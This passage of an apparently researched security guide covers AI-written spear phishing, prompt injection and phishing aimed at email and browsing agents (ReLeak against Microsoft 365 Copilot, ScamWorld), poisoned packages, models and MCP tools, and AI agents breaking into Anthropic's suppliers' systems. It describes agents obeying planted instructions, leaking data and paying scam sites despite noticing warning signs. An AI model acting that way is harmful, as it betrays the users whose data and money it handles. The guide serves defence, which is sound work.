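The AI's click rate was probably lower because the university had warned staff a week earlier that a phishing exercise was coming, and because the team used small models on its own hardware. Letting the emails bypass the university's spam filter had the opposite effect, but a small one, since the filter flagged only one of 3,949 emails when the team tested it separately. The study counted only clicks. Someone who clicks still has to enter a password or approve something before the attacker gains access, and a passkey would block much of that.

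People with the most public information clicked least. Czybik and colleagues found that long profiles led the models to paraphrase and drift off the subject, which made the emails less specific. Removing a few details from staff pages may therefore do little against this kind of attack, although the team still recommends limiting information that someone can link to an email address. It most firmly advises assuming that some people will click and limiting what their accounts can access.

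An earlier experiment produced much higher click rates. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, tested 101 people in four groups. The click rate was 12% for ordinary phishing emails, 54% for both emails by human experts and fully automated AI emails, and 56% for AI emails that a person had helped with. The paper came out in June 2026, but its first version, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, dates from December 2024. The participants were recruited for the study, with about 25 in each group, so 54% is a poor estimate of the click rate in a workplace.

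The experiments reached different conclusions about whether AI matches a skilled human writer. This may be partly because the 2024 experiment was designed to test frontier models, while the university study deliberately excluded them. Models have improved a great deal since both studies, so defenders should treat the university's 10% as a low estimate for trained staff.

### When the reader is an agent

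Attackers can also write messages for an AI to read. In prompt infiltration (AML.T0093), the AI may read the planted email, ticket or document immediately because a rule triggers an agent, or much later because a search returns it. MITRE notes that the text can also be inside an image, such as a scanned invoice, and can affect several users and AI tools.

Drive-by compromise (AML.T0078) relies on text in a web page that the agent visits. AI agent clickbait (AML.T0100) uses buttons, visual cues and prompts in the page's design to lead a browsing agent to click, copy or navigate as the attacker wants. In the worst case, the agent copies malicious code and runs it on the user's computer. ATLAS does not list clickbait or prompt injection as an initial access technique.

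Deceptive messages to agents resemble phishing in that an outsider needs only a way to deliver a message, but the defences differ because the recipient is a program. No employee has to open, click or approve anything, so training staff doesn't help, and staff are unlikely to report a message they haven't read. A message that works on one agent may also work on many others that use the same model and settings.

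Criminals have started to write phishing emails that target both staff and AI assistants. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports that the security company Barracuda found real phishing emails with hidden instructions for AI assistants.

A plausible request can be enough to deceive an agent, even without hidden instructions. In *AgentPhishing*, Tan, Li and Zhao (2026) tested email agents with ordinary-looking requests and excluded any text that tried to override the agent's instructions. Six agents first handled older phishing emails from public collections, and they caught all of them and complied with none.

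The team then used software that revised its method of writing phishing emails based on how each agent responded. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash resisted the new emails well. Qwen3.7-Plus and Kimi-K2.5 often failed to recognize them as phishing and complied, while Grok-4.20 and GPT-5.4 often failed to recognize them but complied less. In a further test, four of nine other agents detected fewer than 10% of the emails and complied with more than 45%.

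The emails that worked best looked like the next step in a job already under way, such as a colleague's request for an access token during a data migration. When Tan and colleagues used appeals to authority and urgency instead, the two agents they tested caught every email. The batches were small and the agents only chose actions or drafted replies, so the exact rates are uncertain. The result still shows that a good score on old phishing emails is weak evidence of safety.

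An agent's instructions can make it far more vulnerable to phishing. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) reports that about 9% to 20% of people fall for simulated phishing, while some email agents failed more than 97% of the time. Those agents had instructions chosen to make them fail, so the comparison is better evidence of the danger of bad configuration than of how agents perform in general.

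Browsing agents have a similar weakness. In *ScamWorld*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 363 reported scam websites and gave agents ordinary tasks on them, such as buying a product or booking a rental. Depending on the model, the agents took the harmful final step in 11% to 35% of cases. They were more likely to make payments than to give away credentials or cryptocurrency wallet details.

Agents often fell for scams they could recognise. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had the 35% rate, yet it identified 98% of the scams when asked to judge the sites. During a task, agents sometimes noticed a warning sign and continued, as though the user's request had authorised whatever the site required. A one-sentence warning in the agents' instructions reduced the failures, but it also made agents less likely to finish tasks on legitimate sites.

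Deceptive page design may fool agents more often than people. *Don't Click That* (2026) cites one test in which it misled agents 70% of the time and people 31%, and another in which more capable agents did worse. Agents did much better with a defence called Veer, which changes the state of the page before they act. *Before Acting, Change the State* (2026) reports one deceptive outcome in 315 trials on one benchmark and a rate of 4.5% on another. Neither benchmark shows how Veer would fare against an attacker who had studied it.

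### ReLeak, a case with no click

On 3 December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) disclosed three ways to steal data through Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's email, chats and files. Simonovich works for Cato Networks, which sells AI security products.

All three began with an email that contained instructions for Copilot. The employee who received it didn't have to open it. When the employee later asked Copilot for something legitimate, Copilot retrieved the email along with other material and followed the instructions. Company data then left by one of three routes: the address of an image, a link to a saved file, or code that Copilot ran. The image route works because many programs fetch images automatically. If the image's address contains stolen text, the attacker's server receives that text with the request.

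The three ReLeak attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot got past Microsoft's defences against prompt injection, Faisal reports in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (2026). They came a year after EchoLeak, a similar flaw in the same product. Microsoft fixed the flaws behind them on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November, and Cato knows of no real attacks that used them, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026).

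Customers couldn't have installed these fixes, because Copilot is Microsoft's service, but they can control whether an assistant combines strangers' email with confidential files, and where its output can go. Limits on output need testing. AIAIAI.FYI notes that Copilot's documentation described a block on outbound traffic from the sandbox where it runs code, but the block failed.

Some products disable an agent's tools while it handles text from outside. MITRE warns that an attacker can get around this by telling the agent to wait for the user's next request. The restriction should therefore last as long as the outside text stays in the conversation or the agent's memory.

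### Checks and signs of failure

A defender can run most of these checks with a test account, a planted message and the login records. The message should ask the agent to do something visible and harmless, such as adding a particular word to its summary.

| Control | How to check it | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|---|
| High-reach accounts require a passkey or hardware key | Try to log in to a test account with a password and a code | The records show a successful login by a weaker method |
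| Device-code login is off where nobody needs it | Start a device-code login with a test account | A device-code login appears for someone who uses no such device |
| Only administrators can approve apps | Ask a test user to approve a harmless app | An app that no administrator recognises can read email or files |
| The help desk calls back before resetting a login | Have a colleague request a reset from an unknown number | A new phone or key joins an account just after a support call |
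| Staff install software only from an approved source | Try to run an unapproved installer on a managed laptop | A new program starts during a video call or after a web search |
| The agent treats outside text as material to work on | Plant the harmless message in an email, a ticket and a shared document | The word appears in the agent's answer |
| The agent can send data only to approved addresses | Have the agent request an image from a test server outside the list | The test server receives the request |
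| A person approves payments, downloads and use of credentials | Give the agent a task on a mock scam site | The agent completes the final step alone |

A pass on the planted-message test is the weakest result in the table because it covers only the wording the team tried. The team should repeat the test with new wording, including polite requests that fit the agent's normal work, and again whenever the model or its instructions change. The limits on outgoing data and on actions without approval matter more because they still apply even if the agent follows a planted message.

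## Compromised software packages, build pipelines and suppliers

A compromised package can reach the release token on Tarn's map without anyone messaging the company's staff or agents. In ATLAS, this is AI software compromise (AML.T0010.001) when the package is specific to AI, such as a machine-learning framework.

### How a package reaches its users

Developers keep a package's source code in a repository, usually on GitHub, where maintainers decide which changes to accept. To release a version, a build pipeline fetches the code and the other packages it relies on, known as dependencies. The pipeline then runs the tests, bundles the result and uploads it to a registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. The registry accepts any upload that comes with a valid publishing token. A user's installer later downloads the package from the registry by name, along with its dependencies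 and their dependencies in turn, so users run a lot of code that they never chose.

An intruder can enter this route in four main ways:

- **A maintainer's account:** The intruder publishes under the maintainer's name, as the attackers who deceived the maintainer of Axios did.
- **A build secret:** Code running in the pipeline copies the publishing token, and the intruder uploads a package from elsewhere.
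- **A dependency:** The intruder compromises a smaller package or a build tool that the target downloads automatically.
- **A lookalike name:** The intruder registers a name that people or programs will confuse with the real one.

Reviewing the source code may not reveal the first two, because the repository can stay clean while the registry serves malware.

In December 2022, an attacker used a duplicate package name to distribute malicious code to users of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning framework. PyTorch's nightly builds, which are daily test versions, needed a package called torchtriton that PyTorch hosted on its own server. The attacker registered the same name on PyPI, and Python's standard installer downloaded PyPI's copy instead of PyTorch's. People who used that installer to install the nightly build on Linux from 25 to 30 December got a program that collected login keys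 and other files. PyTorch's maintainers renamed the dependency and registered the new name on PyPI themselves.

Language models have added another kind of lookalike name, because they sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. For *We Have a Package for You!* (2025), Spracklen and colleagues had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of code. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages recommended by commercial models and 21.7% of those recommended by open models were invented. When the researchers repeated some of the prompts ten times, 43% of the invented names came back every time. An attacker can therefore find a name that a model often invents and register it.

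Those models are old, so current ones may invent fewer package names. But a coding agent can now install a package without a person seeing its name. Checking that the package exists won't help once an attacker has registered it. A safer rule is to let agents install only from an approved list and have a person review additions to it.

### Why attackers want AI middleware

Middleware is software that sits between an organisation's applications and the services they use. One example is LiteLLM, an open-source AI gateway that translates requests into the formats of more than 100 language models. Like any gateway, it holds provider keys, and the machines it runs on often also contain cloud keys and database passwords.

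LiteLLM is also installed on machines whose owners didn't choose it, because other software can install it as a dependency. SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) lists several agent frameworks that can do this and puts LiteLLM's downloads at about 3.4 million a day. The malware that attackers put into LiteLLM in March 2026 searched for OpenAI and Anthropic keys by name, along with every other common kind of credential.

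### The LiteLLM compromise of March 2026

The attack began in the build pipeline of Trivy, an open-source scanner from Aqua Security that LiteLLM's pipeline used to check for known security flaws. In late February, an intruder exploited a badly configured workflow in Trivy's repository and stole credentials for its automation accounts.

SOCRadar attributes this first theft to an autonomous agent called hackerbot-claw and the later attacks to a criminal group called TeamPCP. CloudSEK's *TeamPCP Campaign Timeline* (2026) is less definite, because Aqua found that the agent's behaviour differed from the other activity Aqua examined.

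Aqua replaced the stolen credentials on 1 March but didn't cancel all the old ones at the same time. At least one kept working, and the intruders may have used it to read the replacements.

On 19 March at 17:43 UTC, TeamPCP moved 76 of the 77 version tags on Trivy's GitHub action, the component that runs the scanner in a pipeline. A tag is a movable label, so pipelines set to use an old, trusted version received malicious code instead. Four minutes later, the group used Trivy's release workflow to publish a malicious version, 0.69.4. CloudSEK found that the code inserted into the workflow searched the build machine for secrets and then ran the normal scan, so a job could appear to succeed.

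In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and technology chief describe three weaknesses that let the attack spread to their own software (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026). The pipeline didn't fix which version of the Trivy scanner it used, all its steps shared one environment, and that environment held long-lived credentials for publishing to PyPI and two container registries. The compromised scanner could read all of these credentials, although it needed none of them.

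Attackers published LiteLLM 1.82.7 on PyPI at 10:39 UTC on 24 March and 1.82.8 at 10:52. PyPI quarantined both versions at about 11:19.

The malware in version 1.82.7 ran only when a program loaded the affected part of LiteLLM. Version 1.82.8 added a file named litellm_init.pth, which Python processes whenever it starts, so any Python program in the same environment could trigger the malware. It collected cloud keys, login keys, database passwords and other secrets, then sent them to a domain that imitated LiteLLM's.

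A mistake in the malware exposed it. The start-up file launched a second copy of Python, which processed the same file and launched a third, and so on until the computer crashed. This happened to a machine at FutureSearch, which was the first to report the malware to PyPI, according to its *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026). According to CloudSEK, the package had been installed as a dependency of an MCP plugin in a code editor.

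GitLab's *GHSA-5mg7-485q-xm76* (2026) attributes the malicious LiteLLM releases to a token exposed through Trivy. The link is well supported, but CloudSEK notes that nobody has published a record of the build job that leaked the token or of the login that used it. LiteLLM's early evidence suggested that the attacker bypassed its pipeline and uploaded the files directly to PyPI.

According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the compromise didn't affect the official container image, the hosted service or installations from the GitHub source. The image was safe because its build pinned every dependency to a specific version. LiteLLM told anyone who had run either malicious version to replace every credential on the machine, since deleting the package wouldn't recover data it had already sent.

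The stolen access led to further breaches. SOCRadar reports that CERT-EU, the EU's cybersecurity service, concluded with high confidence that the Trivy stage led to the compromise of a European Commission cloud account and the theft of about 92 GB of compressed data. Mercor, which recruits people to give feedback on AI models, was breached through LiteLLM, according to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*. Information from the Mercor breach helped outsiders guess where Anthropic hosted Claude Mythos, a restricted model.

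### What the figure of 2,500 organisations counts

CloudSEK published an analysis of the data stolen in the LiteLLM attack on 11 August 2026. The next day, Hudson Rock published *Largest AI Supply Chain Breach of 2026* (2026), based on a 153 GB archive of stolen files. News reports that month began to say that the attack had affected more than 2,500 organisations. SOCRadar then examined the dates in a set of records for individual organisations.

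| Count | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 433,909 | Files in the stolen archive | Hudson Rock |
| 118,829 | Collections of data from build machines that researchers could link to an organisation | Hudson Rock |
| 2,488 | Company domains linked to those collections | Hudson Rock |
| 2,188 | Organisations with dated records | SOCRadar |
| 2,085 | Organisations in that set with data collected before 24 March | SOCRadar |

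The last row shows that about 95% of the organisations with dated records had lost data before the malicious LiteLLM releases existed. The earliest record dates from 18:05 UTC on 19 March, 18 minutes after the attackers published the malicious Trivy version. These dates indicate that most of the archive came from the Trivy compromise, although Hudson Rock attributes it to machines that ran LiteLLM. Only 103 organisations in SOCRadar's set first appear on 24 March, though some of the others may have been hit by both compromises.

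The total is also not a count of confirmed victims. The Hacker News (2026) explains that a high-confidence match identifies whose system a file came from, mainly using the machine's identity and the email domains of people who had changed the code. Such a match doesn't show that anyone used a stolen credential. SOCRadar rates 56% of its records as high confidence. Many of the stolen files contain nothing to identify their owner, according to GitGuardian's *Inside the LiteLLM Hack* (2026), so the true number of organisations could also be higher.

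CloudSEK and some news reports describe the roughly 434,000 files as "pipelines", which makes the attack sound larger. One pipeline can produce many files.

An organisation that ran Trivy in its pipelines between 19 and 24 March should check for exposure, even if it never installed LiteLLM, and test that its old keys no longer work. In August, the researcher Kevin Beaumont found that some stolen keys still worked although their owner insisted it had replaced them, according to TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data*.

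### Controls on packages and pipelines

Pinning makes an installer fetch an exact version of a package, but pinning a version number isn't always enough, as the moved Trivy tags show. A hash is more reliable because it is computed from a file's contents, so any change to the file produces a different hash. A lock file can also record hashes for a package's dependencies.

Pinning doesn't verify that the chosen version was safe, and it keeps old flaws in place until someone updates the pin. A team can test whether the pipeline enforces its pins by changing one character of a recorded hash in a test copy and confirming that the build fails.

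A waiting period makes the pipeline refuse any version published in the last few days. This would have kept out both malicious LiteLLM releases, and Dholakia and Jaff planned to add one to their pipeline. The protection depends on somebody else installing the package and noticing the problem first. Without the mistake that crashed FutureSearch's machine, the LiteLLM malware could have remained on PyPI for much longer. A waiting period also delays urgent security fixes, so a named person should be able to approve exceptions.

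A waiting period based on version numbers wouldn't have protected users from the moved Trivy tags either, because their version numbers were old. Only pinning to the exact code would have worked.

Short-lived publishing tokens reduce what an intruder can steal. With trusted publishing, the registry records which repository and workflow may publish a package. When that workflow runs, it proves its identity to the registry and gets a token that expires within minutes, so an intruder who finds a copy in a log the next day can't use it.

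Malicious code inside the publishing job can still use the token until it expires. Datadog Security Labs (2026) notes that later TeamPCP malware abused trusted publishing and read secrets from the memory of build machines. Old long-lived tokens also keep working until someone revokes them, so after the change a team should check that none remain on its registry account.

Isolating build steps keeps a compromised tool away from credentials it doesn't need. After the March attack, LiteLLM began to separate unit tests, integration tests, security scans and publishing into different environments. With this separation, a compromised scanner shouldn't be able to read the publishing credentials. A team can test this by putting a dummy secret in the publishing environment and trying to read it from the scanning job.

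As in Tarn's case, a bad dependency may still tamper with the package itself.

### What a valid signature proves

Signed provenance is a record of how a package was made. The build service records the package's hash, the source repository, the version of the source code and the workflow that built the package, then signs the record with a cryptographic key. Before installing the package, a user's software checks the signature, compares the recorded hash with that of the downloaded file and confirms that the repository is the expected one.

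If all three checks pass, the user knows that the file came from that build and that nobody has changed it since. The signature does not show whether the code is harmful. If an intruder adds malware to the source or takes over the workflow, the build service will still sign the malicious package.

In July 2025, an outsider added code to the repository of the Amazon Q Developer extension, an AI coding assistant, according to AWS security bulletin AWS-2025-015. The outsider used a GitHub token with excessive permissions, found in the project's build configuration. The code instructed the assistant to delete the user's files and cloud resources, and AWS's own release process published it in version 1.84.0. AWS found that a syntax error had stopped the code from running, and replaced the release with version 1.85.0. A valid signature on 1.84.0 would not have revealed the added code, because the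 release was an official AWS build.

Attackers themselves have also started producing signatures. Datadog Security Labs reports that source code released from the TeamPCP campaign can add provenance records to malicious packages through Sigstore, a widely used signing service.

The table compares the controls a user can apply before installing a package.

| Malicious package | Pin to an earlier hash | Wait several days | Check signed provenance |
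|---|---|---|---|
| Trivy 0.69.4 | Stops it | Stops it | Does not stop it, because Trivy's own workflow published it |
| LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | Stops them | Stops them | Would stop direct uploads if LiteLLM's real releases carried provenance |
| Amazon Q extension 1.84.0 | Stops it | Helps if someone finds the code in time | Does not stop it, because AWS's own process published it |
| Package under a name a model invented | No earlier version to pin | Helps if someone reports it in time | Does not stop it, because attackers can sign their own packages |

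Provenance is still worth checking because it can expose a package uploaded with a stolen token from outside the usual pipeline. LiteLLM began signing its container images after the March attack, but its signatures use a single fixed key, so they prove only that someone with access to the key signed the image. Dholakia, Jaffer and colleagues (2026) reported in *Contained* that attackers compromised LiteLLM's release pipeline again in October 2026, despite the new controls.

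Comparing a published package with its source code can reveal code that someone added during or after the build, but not malware that was already in the source. LiteLLM compared its releases from 1.78.0 to 1.82.6 with their source code and found that they matched.

### The Cathedral intrusion and access through suppliers

These controls offer little protection when a supplier runs the software on its own servers, because the customer has no package to pin or inspect. In October 2026, a security startup called Cathedral disclosed that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's internal systems through business software from other companies. Former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency had founded Cathedral months earlier.

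Cathedral's draft report says the agents found a way in within 12 hours. They reached meeting transcripts, details of salaries and job offers, and Slack messages about advanced models. The startup presented this as a warning that weaknesses in ordinary office software can endanger even the most advanced companies. It said it had kept its access to data to a minimum.

Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a limited set of sales, HR and IT systems, but disputed the startup's account of what this meant. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, Cathedral had first spent days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software. Both accounts can be true if the 12 hours cover only the successful route.

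Anthropic also said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. The systems held some business contacts and basic user account records. According to Anthropic, Cathedral didn't reach source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude.

The two companies also disagree about the rules of the test. Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, describes the test as part of Anthropic's authorised programme for reporting flaws. Anthropic accuses Cathedral of breaking some of the programme's rules and failing to disclose everything it did. The Washington Post asked Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI company Cognition, to review the draft report. He considered the findings significant and thought Anthropic could have managed its outside software better, according to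 the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统*, 2026).

Cathedral gained initial access, but the published facts don't show which ATT&CK technique it used. Chowdhary notes that the suppliers and the specific flaws haven't been named. If the agents exploited a flaw in an internet-facing application, the technique would be exploitation of a public-facing application (T1190). If they used a supplier's existing connection to Anthropic, it would be trusted relationship (T1199). Supply-chain compromise (T1195) doesn't fit the available facts, because nobody has reported that Cathedral altered a product before Anthropic received it.

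A customer can limit the damage from a flaw in a supplier's software by restricting what each connected application can read. An application that schedules sales meetings shouldn't be able to open salary records or search every Slack channel. The customer can check this by logging in with the application's account and trying to open data the application doesn't need.

The customer also needs a quick way to disconnect the application. Anthropic disabled the affected software until the suppliers confirmed they had fixed it. A company that can't work without a tool may hesitate to disconnect it, so it should decide in advance who can order the disconnection and how staff will work in the meantime.

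## Malicious models, datasets, containers and agent tools

Besides packages, AI teams download other people's models, datasets, container images and agent tools. A malicious one can run code on the machine that opens it or change how a model behaves.

Suppose Tarn downloads a free model to sort its support email by urgency. If the file runs an attacker's code when it loads, the attacker can reach whatever that machine can reach, which might include the key to the AI gateway. An attacker who has only altered the weights makes the model sort some emails wrongly but gains no access.

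A malware scan may find hidden code, but it can't show whether someone altered the weights. Testing the model's answers may expose such changes, but any hidden code will have already run by then, so a team needs to scan first and test afterwards. Altered behaviour is more dangerous when the model controls an agent, because the agent may use its tools for the attacker.

### Why loading some model files runs code

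Python's pickle format saves the objects that make up a model as a list of steps for rebuilding them, and loading the file means carrying out those steps. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds of step that an attacker can abuse: importing a function from the software on the machine, calling it, and changing an existing object. A legitimate file might use such steps to rebuild a layer of the model, but an attacker can use them to run system commands while the file loads, before anyone has asked the model a question.

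Formats such as Safetensors and GGUF store only data in a fixed layout, so the files contain no instructions to execute. For teams that still need pickle files, PyTorch offers a restricted loader that allows only approved functions. Restricted loaders also reject some legitimate models. For example, PickleBall failed to load 51 of 252 harmless models in its evaluation. Users may respond by turning off the restriction, so teams should search their code for places where it is disabled.

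Safer formats don't remove every way to run code. The loading software can also have flaws, and *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports some in Keras and Skops, two other tools that save and load models. A model's repository may also contain scripts or notebooks, which can run code regardless of the format of the weights.

Templates and configuration files can change a model's behaviour without any software flaw. MITRE notes that an attacker can use intended features of the software that runs the model, such as its support for the template in a GGUF file. A team should read all templates and configuration files before approving a model and check them for changes after every update.

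### What model scanners miss

Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 repositories on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. All dated from July 2025 to June 2026 and had more than 1,000 downloads a month. Of these, 929 (9.3%) contained pickle files.

That figure counts repositories that use a risky format, not malicious models. Hugging Face's scan labelled 21 of the pickle files unsafe, but the researchers inspected all 21 and found nothing malicious. Most were image-recognition models that use an ordinary Python function that attackers also use.

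The researchers then tested four scanners, including their own, DITTO, on 959 harmless files and 92 malicious ones. In DITTO, a language model judges how each file uses the functions it imports.

| Scanner | Files it could read | Harmless files flagged | Malicious files missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% |
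| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% |

The last two columns cover only files the scanner could read. Seven of the malicious files used packaging that AI frameworks can open but ModelScan, PickleScan and Fickling can't. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, has a perfect score for missed files only because the calculation leaves out those seven. A team should reject any file its scanner can't read.

DITTO's score depends on the language model inside it. With GPT-4.1-nano, a small older model, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files. The missed files were simple attack demonstrations that did no real damage, but a scanner should still flag them.

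### When a name changes owner

A model hub usually identifies a model by its owner's account name followed by the model's name. If the owner deletes the account and the hub allows new users to take old names, an attacker can register the account name, create a model with the original model's name and upload any file. Programs that request the model by name will then download the attacker's file without an error.

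Renamed accounts can cause the same problem. A hub may redirect requests from the old name to the new one, so programs that use the old name keep working and nobody updates them. If a stranger later registers the old name, those programs may start fetching the stranger's files.

Pinning a model to an exact revision protects against this, because the new owner's repository won't contain that revision and the download will fail. Keeping an approved copy in the organisation's own registry also prevents an outage if the original disappears. A team can find exposed systems by searching its code and configuration files for model names without a revision, then checking who owns each account now.

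Agent tools can also change hands or move without changing their names. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) compared successive versions of 8,900 servers in the public MCP registry and found that 370 (4.2%) had moved to a different host under the same name. Kraishan expects that most were routine moves, but neither the registry nor a user's software can distinguish a routine move from a takeover. The software that connects to a tool should therefore record the tool's host and require approval again if the host changes.

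### Writable container registries

If a registry lets anyone overwrite its files, an attacker can replace them without taking over a name. TrendAI's *Silent Sabotage*, a study from the security company Trend Micro, searched the internet for private container registries that their owners had left open. News reports on the study usually give three figures, which count different things: over 8,000 exposed registries, 70% of them writable, and 1,453 AI models.

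| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 8,817 | Registries that anyone could open without logging in |
| 6,259 | Registries among those 8,817 that appeared to accept uploads |
| 3,579 | Registries whose contents the researchers analysed |
| 1,453 | Different models in container images from the analysed registries |

The researchers inferred from each registry's responses to web requests whether it was writable, without uploading anything. Their estimate is plausible because an independent researcher tried uploading harmless images to 4,569 open registries and succeeded in 3,719. Strangers could access the 1,453 models, but the study doesn't establish that all of them were in writable registries or that anyone had tampered with them.

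Trend Micro describes the related ATLAS case, AML.CS0028, as based on a real-world attack. The open registries were real, and some belonged to companies that sell camera systems to cities, but the researchers simulated the attack in a mock-up. They downloaded a container image, took out the model, altered it, and put the image back in the registry for other machines to fetch.

Almost half of the models were in the ONNX format, which has no built-in way to show who made a file or whether someone has changed it. An attacker could alter the weights so that the model fails only on particular inputs, and ordinary accuracy tests might not reveal the change.

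A registry should require a login even for test systems, refuse connections from the public internet and log every upload. The team should also keep a hash of each approved image outside the registry and have machines fetch images by hash instead of by tag. To test the registry, someone can try to list its contents and upload a harmless image from an outside machine without logging in. An upload that matches no build job is a sign that these controls have failed.

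### When poisoned data gives an attacker access

MITRE's entry for compromised data (AML.T0010.002) covers both malware in a dataset and false examples or labels. Malware can give an attacker access if it runs, for instance when someone opens a dataset saved as a pickle file, while false examples or labels only affect the model trained on them.

An attacker may be able to manipulate a model without breaking into anyone's system. MITRE records a 2020 case in which someone submitted many altered copies of a ransomware program to VirusTotal, a service where anyone can share suspicious files. Some of the copies wouldn't run but still counted as the same ransomware family. Security companies that train models on such files could have taken in bad data.

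In TrendAI's more recent simulation, the attacker first gained access to an open registry and then used it to alter a finished model. The altered model gave wrong results but didn't give the attacker any further access. Trend Micro calls this data poisoning, although the attacker changed the model itself, not its training data.

Manipulating a model can give an attacker access when the model decides who gets in or controls tools. A poisoned face-recognition model might let the attacker log in, and a poisoned model in an agent might use the agent's tools when a particular phrase appears. At Tarn, a poisoned email sorter would be a nuisance, but the same model in the support agent could expose customer records. A defender should therefore rank the risk of poisoned data by what the model trained on it will be able to do.

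### Three ways to poison an agent tool

An agent's model reads a description of each tool, requests actions from it, and reads the results. An attacker can poison the description, the code that performs the action, or the result. MITRE lists these three separately under agent tool poisoning (AML.T0110).

| What the attacker poisons | What happens | MITRE's label | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition (AML.T0110.000) | Instructions in the tool's description or help text steer the model | Demonstrated | Read the full text that the model receives, and compare it after every update |
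| Implementation (AML.T0110.001) | The tool's code does something extra while giving the expected result | Realized | Review the code, and compare what the tool did with what the agent requested |
| Runtime response (AML.T0110.002) | The tool returns instructions or false information along with real results | Feasible | Check results outside the agent, and require approval for risky actions that follow |

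A poisoned tool definition can cause harm even if the agent never uses that tool. The model often receives the descriptions of all connected tools together, so text in one description can change how it uses another tool. A person may miss the text because the application may show only part of what the model receives.

Defences against prompt injection don't stop a poisoned implementation, because the harmful step is in ordinary code and works even if the model resists every injected instruction. A poisoned response can come from a tool that the user has already approved, and it may have exactly the format that the agent expects.

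An attacker can add any of these to a tool that was harmless when people adopted it. MITRE calls this a supply chain rug pull (AML.T0109). It works because organisations often examine a tool carefully before installing it but check its updates less closely.

### The Postmark MCP case

The malicious email tool in the earlier ATLAS example has a real counterpart. Companies use Postmark to send email from their software. Postmark had published the code for an MCP server that lets agents send email through its service, but it had not put the server on npm. Somebody else copied the code and published it there as postmark-mcp.

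The publisher looked trustworthy. According to Koi, a company that sells software for blocking malicious packages, the account belonged to a software engineer who used a real name and had a history of legitimate projects. The first 15 versions worked as expected, and developers recommended the tool to colleagues.

Version 1.0.16 of the Postmark-MCP package came out on 17 September 2025, according to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package*. It added one line of code that sent a blind copy of every email to an address the developer controlled. The intended recipients still got their messages, so nothing appeared to be wrong. The copied emails could include password resets, invoices and internal documents.

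Koi's monitoring software flagged the change in behaviour. A public malware database listed the package on 26 September, according to OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025). The developer didn't reply when Koi asked for an explanation, but deleted the package from npm. The deletion didn't affect copies people had already installed, which went on forwarding email.

Nobody has published a reliable count of the victims. Koi guessed that about 300 organisations were affected, assuming that a fifth of 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use. ThaiCERT puts the total at just over 1,643 downloads before the package's removal, only slightly more than Koi's figure for a single week. Koi's estimate of 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day is therefore probably too high.

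Postmark said the package was an impersonation and that its own service remained secure. It told users to remove the package, check their email logs and consider replacing any credentials they had sent by email. Checking Postmark's documentation before installation would have shown that the npm package wasn't official. Pinning the tool to an earlier version would also have kept out the malicious line.

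A person who approved the agent's draft probably wouldn't have seen the extra recipient, because the tool added it afterwards. A firewall that allowed traffic to Postmark would probably have let the copy through too, because it was part of an ordinary request. A better check is to compare the recipients in the email service's log with those the agent requested.

### How common malicious tools and skills are

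Kraishan's census covered all 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry in August 2026. An automated scan of the code of 14,353 of them found no hidden instructions in any tool's definition. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) cites an earlier study of 1,899 open-source servers that reported tool poisoning in 5.5%. The studies used different samples and scanners, so the figures don't show a decline.

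Kraishan's result is good evidence that obvious instructions are rare in definitions. The scanner could have missed disguised wording, and it didn't check for extra recipients like the one in the Postmark case.

Ordinary security flaws, which can let an attacker in through an honest developer's server, were much more common. The scanner flagged 9.6% of servers for accepting network connections without proper authentication, but Kraishan lowered the estimate to 6.8% after checking a sample by hand. *Exposed by Design* (2026) tested 414 live servers on the internet and led to 68 registered vulnerabilities.

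Researchers have also found malicious agent skills. A skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads to learn a task. The scripts typically run with all the permissions of the user who installed them. Three studies searched public collections of skills: *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), *MalSkills* (2026) and *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026).

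| Study | Skills searched | Malicious skills found | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% |
| *MalSkills* | About 150,000 | 400 | 0.27% |
| *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* | 134,934 | 82 that hid their purpose | 0.06% |

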